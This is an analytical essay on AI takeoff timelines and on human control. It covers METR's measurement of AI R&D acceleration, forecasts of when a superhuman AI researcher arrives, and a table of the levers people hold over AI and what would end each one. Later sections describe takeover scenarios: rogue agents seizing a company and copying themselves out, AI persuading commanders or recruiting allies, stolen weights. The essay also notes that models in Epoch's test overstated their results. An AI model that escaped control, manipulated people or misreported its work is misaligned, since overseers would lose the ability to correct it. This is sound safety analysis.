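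| When compute growth slows | Wait before takeoff | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 years | 3 years |
| Only before takeoff | 13 years | 3 years |
| Only during takeoff | 3 years | 13 years |

The last two rows both end after about 16 years. A government that needs five years from the first clear signs to a working law would be too late in the middle row and have eight years to spare in the last. The middle row's ten extra years before takeoff would be useful for safety research and for drafting laws, but people would have to do that work before most of them saw any reason to hurry.

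Better software can cancel most of the delay from slower chip growth. If AI researchers make algorithms 30 times as efficient each year during takeoff, effective compute grows 135-fold a year with fast chip growth, and takeoff lasts 11 months. With slow chip growth, effective compute grows 42-fold a year and takeoff lasts 14 months, so the slowdown in chips adds three months instead of ten years. It would add years only if the shortage of chips also slowed the search for better algorithms, either because experiments need the chips or because the best algorithms work only at larger scale. The same is true of a deliberate cap on compute.

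A steeper scaling law is harder to avoid because it applies to effective compute from any source. With α = 0.1, a halving takes about 1,000 times the compute, and the takeoff lengthens from 14 months to 22. But a hard limit on pretraining may not even delay takeoff if AI gets most of its abilities from reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that further training of today's base models could produce a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently.

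The effect of the chip shortage the post predicts for 2032 also depends on when AI becomes able to do most AI research. If that happens in 2027 or 2028 and takeoff lasts a year or two, takeoff will end before the shortage begins, so the shortage won't lengthen the response window. If it happens in 2031, the shortage would begin during takeoff and could lengthen its later stages. If it doesn't happen until 2035, slow growth in compute will probably have caused part of the delay, and chips will still be scarce when takeoff begins.

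## What was measured at AI companies in 2026 and how forecasters read it

Much of the recent evidence on how soon AI will do most AI research comes from one company. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later.

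METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, they held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Donations fund METR, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR neither asked for nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

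METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most but not all of the team shared this judgement, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

### The capability index

The public part of the case uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

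The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, making the later rise look too steep, or that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

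The answer also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, and otherwise no change in pace. Newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation hard to defend.

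However, progress may have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the steeper line began ten weeks after Mythos. A jump from one unusually large model happens only once, so on this reading the lasting speed-up is closer to 1.6-fold. dprkay guesses that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

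Progress seems to have stayed on the steeper line since METR's visit. In early December, Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic had mentioned an internal model with a score of 186.3, while the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 179.4. Scores on METR's graph have been rising by about 29 points a year, so the 6.9-point gap puts anyone who judges Anthropic by its public models nearly three months behind.

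### What caused the speed-up

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. But AI still can't make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although staff described early signs that this might change soon. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to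 AI, which Anthropic redacted.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running page of comments, offers a rival explanation in a comment added after METR's findings came out. The industry's pace nearly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but that speedup was really OpenAI's. The pace of Anthropic's models didn't double until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and in 2024 nobody credited coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

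This objection is serious because OpenAI's faster pace lasted, so a lasting rise at Anthropic isn't by itself evidence that AI caused it. The objection also fits METR's view of late 2025. METR believes the cause has since changed, but METR's reasons are among the material Anthropic removed.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR told readers where redactions mattered to its conclusions, and conceded that readers had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and that one team member had received and declined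 a job offer from Anthropic. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

Seeing the redacted material might not settle the matter. METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

The exact size of the speed-up matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company told the public that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that a private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's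 Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it might imminently meet the doubled-pace condition. Reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether the speed-up reaches the threshold of 2 depends heavily on the method used.

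### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Doubling the pace requires much more than doubling researchers' output, and Cotra (2026) estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

If training compute grows no faster than before, all of the acceleration has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they used to supply two thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

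Cotra converts this into labour using the Cobb–Douglas formula, with equal weights on labour and compute for experiments. If that compute is fixed, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so a pace two to three times as fast corresponds to four to nine times as much labour.

That would have been enough to double the pace at the start. But faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the figure may be around ten, though it could be substantially higher or lower.

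Her result is sensitive to her starting estimate of the overall pace. The table repeats her arithmetic for other estimates, assuming that algorithms used to supply half of progress and that AI caused the whole speed-up. It leaves out her last step, which adjusts for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
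| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.8 times |
| 2 | 3 | 9 times |
| 3 | 5 | 25 times |

METR, or a reader refitting its graph, considers every figure in the left-hand column possible. The highest labour figure is almost ten times the lowest. Tighter limits on compute would raise all the figures. With the substitution estimate from American factories, for example, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about 22 times the labour instead of nine.

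Cotra compares tenfold labour to every researcher thinking, reading, talking and typing ten times as fast. She stresses that this is different from giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speedup by hiring any number of people. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

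### How far to trust what researchers report

In October, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good.

The 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Such estimates also depend on what people think they are estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration as one where the company would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post considered even a factor of four very unlikely by that standard. Someone who has just watched an agent write a day's code in ten minutes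 may well be estimating only the speedup in coding.

Experiments have also shown that such impressions can be unreliable. In an early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a range from 2% to 39%, yet they believed it was saving them time (METR, 2026). METR thinks programmers probably do gain more now, but its later trial could hardly measure the gain, because cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour changed who took part and because METR couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

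Surveys give much lower numbers than the Slack polls. When METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times a year later. Around March 2025, the programmers in the trial were working more slowly with AI. METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in its review of an Anthropic risk report from February, citing the small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

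Records of work don't rely on people's impressions, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. He had to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, although AI can easily write more lines than a job needs. Some of his colleagues disagree.

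The agreement between 10 and 12 therefore adds little. The Slack figure could be several times too high, and so could Cotra's if the true acceleration is nearer 1.4. Even a correct figure of 12 would not settle how much progress depends on compute. Under Cotra's formula, 12 times the labour makes algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast and overall progress slightly more than twice as fast. Under the factory estimate, the increases are 2.6 times and 1.8 times, and METR's data are not enough to determine which is right.

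### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its own forecasts. The group's model simulates the software feedback loop step by step. In the model, better AI does more of the coding and has better research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments a company can complete, and research taste determines how much the company learns from each. The resulting software improvements and growth in training compute produce better AI for the next step. The group runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

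Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, relative to the historical pace. This is about 80% of a doubling on a ratio scale (2<sup>0.8</sup> = 1.74). The estimate puts Anthropic about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in 2025. Less than three months before the update, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's model. Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) sooner than his co-authors, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

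All of them now think a SAR will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives before 2028. If both happen on that schedule, they will arrive less than a year apart.

They reached these numbers by comparing several methods.

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| The model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
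| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extra speed-up from each further point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated, extended | late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in labour, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

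The dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods ignore the help AI will give in the meantime, which is one reason they give later dates than the full model. Changing a single assumption also shifts the dates from some methods. The calculation from index points gives December 2027 if the staff's reports of their gains are accurate, and July 2027 if AI contributed nothing meaningful until a year ago, because the gains must then have come faster.

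To get the February 2027 forecast, the group kept only the very few simulated histories that matched METR's figure. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That could be right, since Opus 5.5 did better than this in Sherburn's test, but she gave it problems with a score attached. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because AI's contribution had grown less steeply in the histories that remained. The group looked for reasons why its model had missed the acceleration and reached no firm conclusion. The model's structure may be wrong, and selecting the runs that fit doesn't correct that.

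The methods also share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's assessment, and others on what Anthropic or its staff reported. For example, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from the company's data and projected that AI would lead its internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, several of these forecasts would be too early for the same reason, so their rough agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

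People's surprise at the news depended on what they had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz, who had already assumed that AI companies' warnings about their own progress were sincere, changed his mind only slightly. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the document it published with Opus 5.5.

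### Earlier automation and an accelerating loop

A SAR in 2027 would make takeoff start earlier, but not necessarily make it fast. Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI already helps more, and is improving faster, than he had realised. He considers them only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence.

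He divides the loop into three links. A more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable AI.

He now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger, because about two years' worth of progress on the index brought far more extra labour than he would have predicted.

Davidson learned less about whether labour can substitute for compute. A doubled pace without faster growth in compute counts against the most extreme view, that extra researchers hardly help unless they also get more chips. An earlier version of his post said METR's result ruled out strong bottleneck views held by some economists, but he softened the claim six days later. Limits that take hold only at several times today's pace, which he had always found the most plausible, would not have shown up yet. Nor would a limit that arises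 because algorithms pay off only in ever larger training runs. METR did find no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights this finding. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

The remaining link, from research effort to capability, looks a little stronger. If something other than AI caused part of the acceleration, and neither hiring nor compute for experiments sped up, then each unit of research must now achieve more. Sceptics who deny that AI supplied the extra labour would have to accept this explanation under the same conditions, and higher research productivity would also strengthen the loop.

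Davidson's argument holds if progress did speed up, but hiring weakens it more than he suggests. Anthropic was growing quickly, and at least one of its researchers thought hiring was the main cause of the speedup. More staff would explain the speedup even if no part of the feedback loop had become stronger.

He is unsure whether the loop will accelerate and is less confident in an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be. If the loop doesn't accelerate, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. The ten years of progress that a slow takeoff might otherwise need would then take about three and a half to five years. METR's findings are thus better evidence of when the response window will open than of how long it will last.

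### Tests of research without human help

While METR measured how fast people and AI make progress together, Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent something important by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and neither model had seen. Each model spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent by itself.

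This result is compatible with METR's findings. A company can move twice as fast because AI takes an afternoon to set up experiments that used to take two days, while people still supply the ideas. But the result counts against forecasts that extend the current trend to a SAR, since a SAR has to supply the ideas too. One task is a small sample, and a method that took people years to find may be an unusually hard target.

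*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader complaint about benchmarks by comparing forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. Forecasters often express an AI's ability as a time horizon. A one-hour horizon at 80% reliability, for example, means that the AI completes 80% of tasks that would take a person an hour. Scores on the Epoch index, converted into time horizons, suggest that the best model on September 1 had a horizon of about 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam's central figure from OpenAI's records is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and his figure from Google's is about nine minutes. When he compares the same models on both measures, the gaps are smaller but still 33-fold and 41-fold. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

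Naam has good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how reliably AI handles messy work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from METR's tests of public models that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. But short horizons don't rule out a large speed-up. A researcher who gives an agent a hundred small jobs a day may gain a great deal even if a fifth of them fail, as long as the failures are quick to spot. Critics have also told Naam that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks in the records may be impossible for anyone. He has little Anthropic data to answer them with, and calls the company's redactions irresponsible.

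People who follow this evidence closely still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029. In a debate, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, put the chance at 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

Davidson's distinction suggests one way such a gap can arise. Suppose two people both give a 60% chance that AI automates AI research early enough for an explosion before 2029. One thinks the loop would then have a one in three chance of accelerating, which makes the overall chance of an explosion 20%. The other puts the chance of acceleration at 85%, which makes the overall chance 51%. Faster progress at Anthropic in 2027 could change their shared 60%. But as long as people still do part of the research and the number of chips keeps growing, that progress would be much weaker evidence about whether the loop would accelerate without human researchers or a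 growing number of chips.

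## What humans still control during a takeoff and when that ends

A feedback loop with no human researchers in it would still run on chips that people own, in buildings they guard, with electricity they supply. At the start of a takeoff, whoever controls one of these can slow or stop the loop. They lose that leverage if the control stops working or if nobody is willing to use it.

| Source of leverage | What people can do with it | What would end it |
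|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Cut the supply to a data centre, which stops every model in it | AI runs its own power plants, or works at more sites than anyone can find |
| Data centres | Switch off chips or restrict what they run | AI operates the software that manages and guards the buildings |
| Chip factories | Withhold new chips | Robots run the factories, or better software makes the existing chips sufficient |
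| Model weights (the file of numbers a model learned in training) | Delete a model or decide who may run it | Someone steals the file, or the model copies itself elsewhere |
| Money | Refuse to pay for the next training run | AI earns enough to pay for it |
| Law | Inspect, fine or close a company | Officials can't tell what is happening, or AI loyal to someone else does the enforcing |
| Physical labour | Refuse to build, repair or guard | Robots do the work, or people keep following an AI's instructions |

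These controls take effect at very different speeds. Cutting the power stops a model immediately, while a ban on new chips has no effect until the next delivery would have arrived. If a takeoff is driven by software improvements alone and lasts a year, control of the chip factories gives people hardly any influence over it.

An off switch is also of little use if shutting down the AI would do too much damage. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) proposes measuring this dependence by comparing how much an industry would lose without its people and without its AI. AI reaches "adequacy" when it could produce anything at all by itself, "parity" when losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner only slows the computer down. In April 2026, Cotra expected AI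 research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later.

As an industry loses less output without its people, their threat to stop work becomes weaker. Switching off its AI also does more damage as the industry comes to depend on it. But people can depend on machines and still control them. Cotra points out that farms would produce nothing without people and would probably lose well over 90% of their output without machinery, yet farmers have no trouble controlling their tractors. Dependence becomes dangerous when the machines can act against the people who rely on them, or when somebody else can use the machines against those people.

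### Why software can outrun the physical world

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the software feedback loop from two slower ones. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips train better AI. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips also grows.

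| Loop | Work AI has to take over | Main delay in each cycle | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at an AI company | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About 65% | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
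| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and war. The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because they face weaker diminishing returns. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design adds to that. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 90% when all three loops run together. If the software loop stalls, an explosion could still come later, through factories.

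Software research will probably be automated first. The work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can produce the training data by recording what their own staff do. Chip research requires physical experiments and specialised knowledge that researchers pass from master to apprentice outside the AI companies. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

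The delays then put the physical world further behind software. Suppose a new chip factory takes two and a half years to build. A company that trains a new model every three months can train ten in that time. If software efficiency doubles with each model, the company's existing chips will do about a thousand times as much work before the factory delivers its first chip.

How many people could stop a takeoff depends on which feedback loop drives it. Whoever owns the existing chips and the best algorithms would control a software explosion, and they would most likely be in the United States, possibly in a single company. If progress also requires better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have influence too, because they control parts of the supply chain. If it requires many more chips, mining, construction and energy companies also have influence, as do countries that can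 expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia. The Dutch government, for example, could delay a takeoff that required new lithography machines, but not one that ran on chips already installed in Texas.

Forethought describes three ways a takeoff could go. In the gradual case, neither better software nor better chip designs are enough to make progress accelerate. AI improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until industrial growth speeds it up, so many owners and governments keep leverage for years. In the bumpy case, a software explosion stalls after roughly a thousandfold improvement, and the slower loops start later. In the rapid case, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips. The industrial loops then start fast, before the software loop has visibly slowed.

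Even fully automated industry might not grow very fast at first. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on what industries buy from each other to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. If AI began with enough machinery to replace 1% of the human-run industry it relies on, it would need almost seven years at that rate to replace the rest. But this estimate assumes familiar machinery. Forethought notes that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days, so much faster growth is possible, although a fly's brain can't run general software.

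### One date for AGI and three different decades

Cotra measures takeoff by how many years of progress physical technology makes in each calendar year, a measure that shows how much depends on these delays. She assumes that in mid-2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. People who accept that starting point can still disagree about nearly everything afterwards. The rates of progress in this table are invented, but they follow the views she describes.

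| View | Years of progress per calendar year | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | 1.5 | 9 months of technology |
| Slow takeoff | 20 | 10 years |
| Fast takeoff | 400 | 200 years |

A country nine months ahead in weapons has a modest advantage over its rivals, but one two centuries ahead could probably impose its will on all of them. The value of a pause depends just as much on the speed of takeoff. Cotra argues that in a fast takeoff, a pause could give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200. Some sceptics think AI may be necessary just to keep research going at its old pace, so for them a pause would mostly delay useful inventions.

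The views also differ on when people would lose the leverage they get from running industry. On the slow view, they would lose it gradually and visibly as robots spread through mines and factories. On the fast view, power companies and chipmakers would still seem indispensable until AI suddenly invented replacements for what they supply.

### The case that leverage lasts

AI depends on people until something else can build and repair the equipment it runs on. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain power stations, mine very pure quartz, turn the quartz into chips and build the robots that do the work. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this stage would also destroy itself. She thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and might be within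 five.

The technology writer Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gives AI self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Six years earlier, he had reported on robots that delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well and seemed to need no breakthrough. He wrote that they might soon be everywhere, but that still hasn't happened.

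Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Repairs are a large obstacle, since a robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out every week. Manufacturing knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the workers never wrote down much of what they knew.

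Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, and she suspects the robots mostly need better brains. AI might also avoid the need for robots by inventing small self-replicating machines that are more like living cells. Lee's examples come from companies with human engineers and limited budgets, so they may be a poor guide to what superhuman engineers could do with a whole industry behind them. But motors would still wear out and concrete would still take time to set, and Cotra's own estimate in this debate is also in years.

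People may not be able to use their labour as leverage even while AI still needs it, because enough of them would have to know whom they were working for and refuse together. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and followed instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. Most people already take instructions from managers they have never met, so an AI with money might not have to force anybody. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

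Armed force may be harder for AI to acquire than labour. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026), who commanded a US Army company, argues that AI agents could have disabled almost none of its helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, worth about $400 million, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. People operate and guard such equipment, and most of it isn't connected to the internet. Even the drones need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

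An AI that wanted military power would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade commanders not to fight. Steckler finds obstacles on every path and concludes that so many unlikely events are unlikely to all happen. That is true of the steps along any one path, but the AI needs only one path to work, so having several raises its overall chance. He is most convincing about seized weapons, because he knows the equipment and armies would have to replace most of it before an AI could use it. His argument is weaker on persuasion, because persuading a general requires no new hardware. An AI that controlled the company that builds its successors might also leave humans unable to correct the course of events, without having to fight an army.

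People may also keep control inside AI companies by remaining necessary there. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify, while people handle the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He welcomes this bottleneck because each time people step in, they have a chance to notice that something is wrong. People could lose that chance if AI built its successors in a closed loop, with no human involvement. He thinks regulators should focus on that loop rather than on limiting computing power. His view that people remain a bottleneck fits METR's finding that Anthropic still needed them for the most important parts of model training.

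### Christiano's scenario

Christiano, who expected a gradual takeoff in 2018, now thinks people could lose control within months. He heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. In an interview for Patel's podcast, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave roughly a one in three chance that superintelligence, by which he means AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, arrives within a year if development continues without slowing. He said the risk of an AI takeover in the same year looked closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

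*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes a scenario that starts inside an AI company. AI does more and more of the research, the company's agents quickly grow in number and quality, and the company eventually loses control of them. A group of rogue agents gains effective control of the company and copies itself beyond it. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally the government. Christiano considers it urgent to find out whether such AI is three, six or twelve months away, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

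One objection is that AI trained only in data centres would know too little about the world to defeat anyone in it. Christiano answers that superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience, so it could make up for what its training left out. This contradicts Lee's view that practical knowledge takes decades to rebuild, and nobody has tested either claim on superhuman AI. But the early steps of the scenario happen in computer systems, where AI has had the most practice. Lee's and Steckler's obstacles apply mainly to the last step, and by then people would have lost the model weights, the data centres and much of the communications they would need to organise a response.

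An AI could also stop people from using the controls that still worked. Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto that November, and *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was out of control or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it. Power stations would still have switches and soldiers would still have weapons, but the people in charge of them might not agree on whose orders to follow. Steckler's point that people operate military equipment is therefore less reassuring, because those people have to decide whom to believe.

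Christiano doesn't think developers have a dependable way to keep superintelligence under control. In Patel's summary, no single current method has better than even odds of working, and the hope is that AI will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion. Companies would then depend on AI's help when they were least able to check it.

His one in three is a personal judgement, and others who follow the field are less sure. Erdil gave an intelligence explosion before 2029 a 20% chance, and his median for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well AI would treat people once it vastly outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. If AI would treat people well, losing control would be less of a disaster, but people would still have no way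 to correct AI if they had misjudged how it would treat them.

### Stolen weights

Theft of model weights or research secrets could end the time humans have to respond, even if every AI obeyed its owner. Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own chips, and the company that trained it can't take the copy back. Research secrets are even harder to guard, because a person can remember an important idea and pass it on.

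If the company sees signs that its next model would be dangerous, it may want to stop. Stopping would have delayed that model before the theft, but now a rival can continue from the same point. The company's government then has to choose between allowing development it considers unsafe and letting an adversary go ahead alone. Gibbs reports that Christiano regards this as one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome. In his interview with Patel, Christiano argued that the companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and secrets.

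A stolen model is of little use without chips. A country with a tenth as many chips as the original owner could run only a tenth as many copies, so its research would be slower at first. Three to four doublings of software efficiency would make up the difference, and in a software explosion each doubling might take weeks. The stolen copy also becomes outdated quickly if the owner keeps improving its own model. If the owner stops, the thief catches up and then moves ahead. Theft therefore does the most damage to a country's ability to slow down, even though ownership of the data centres doesn't visibly change.

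### Dependence

People might also give up their leverage voluntarily. Companies and governments could hand over work and decisions to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, until people have little influence left. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and one quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes it as "a civilization-scale problem". No single step would look like a takeover, so there may be no event that prompts anyone to respond.

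Law is especially exposed to this, because it works only as long as officials, soldiers and engineers carry it out, and these people can refuse an illegal order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders could replace them with AI workers loyal only to the leaders. Someone might also build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI, or keep the most powerful systems for a small group. In these cases a few people would still control AI, but everyone else would have lost the ability to change what it did, even if it obeyed those few people perfectly. Most discussion of takeover instead concerns AI that disobeys.

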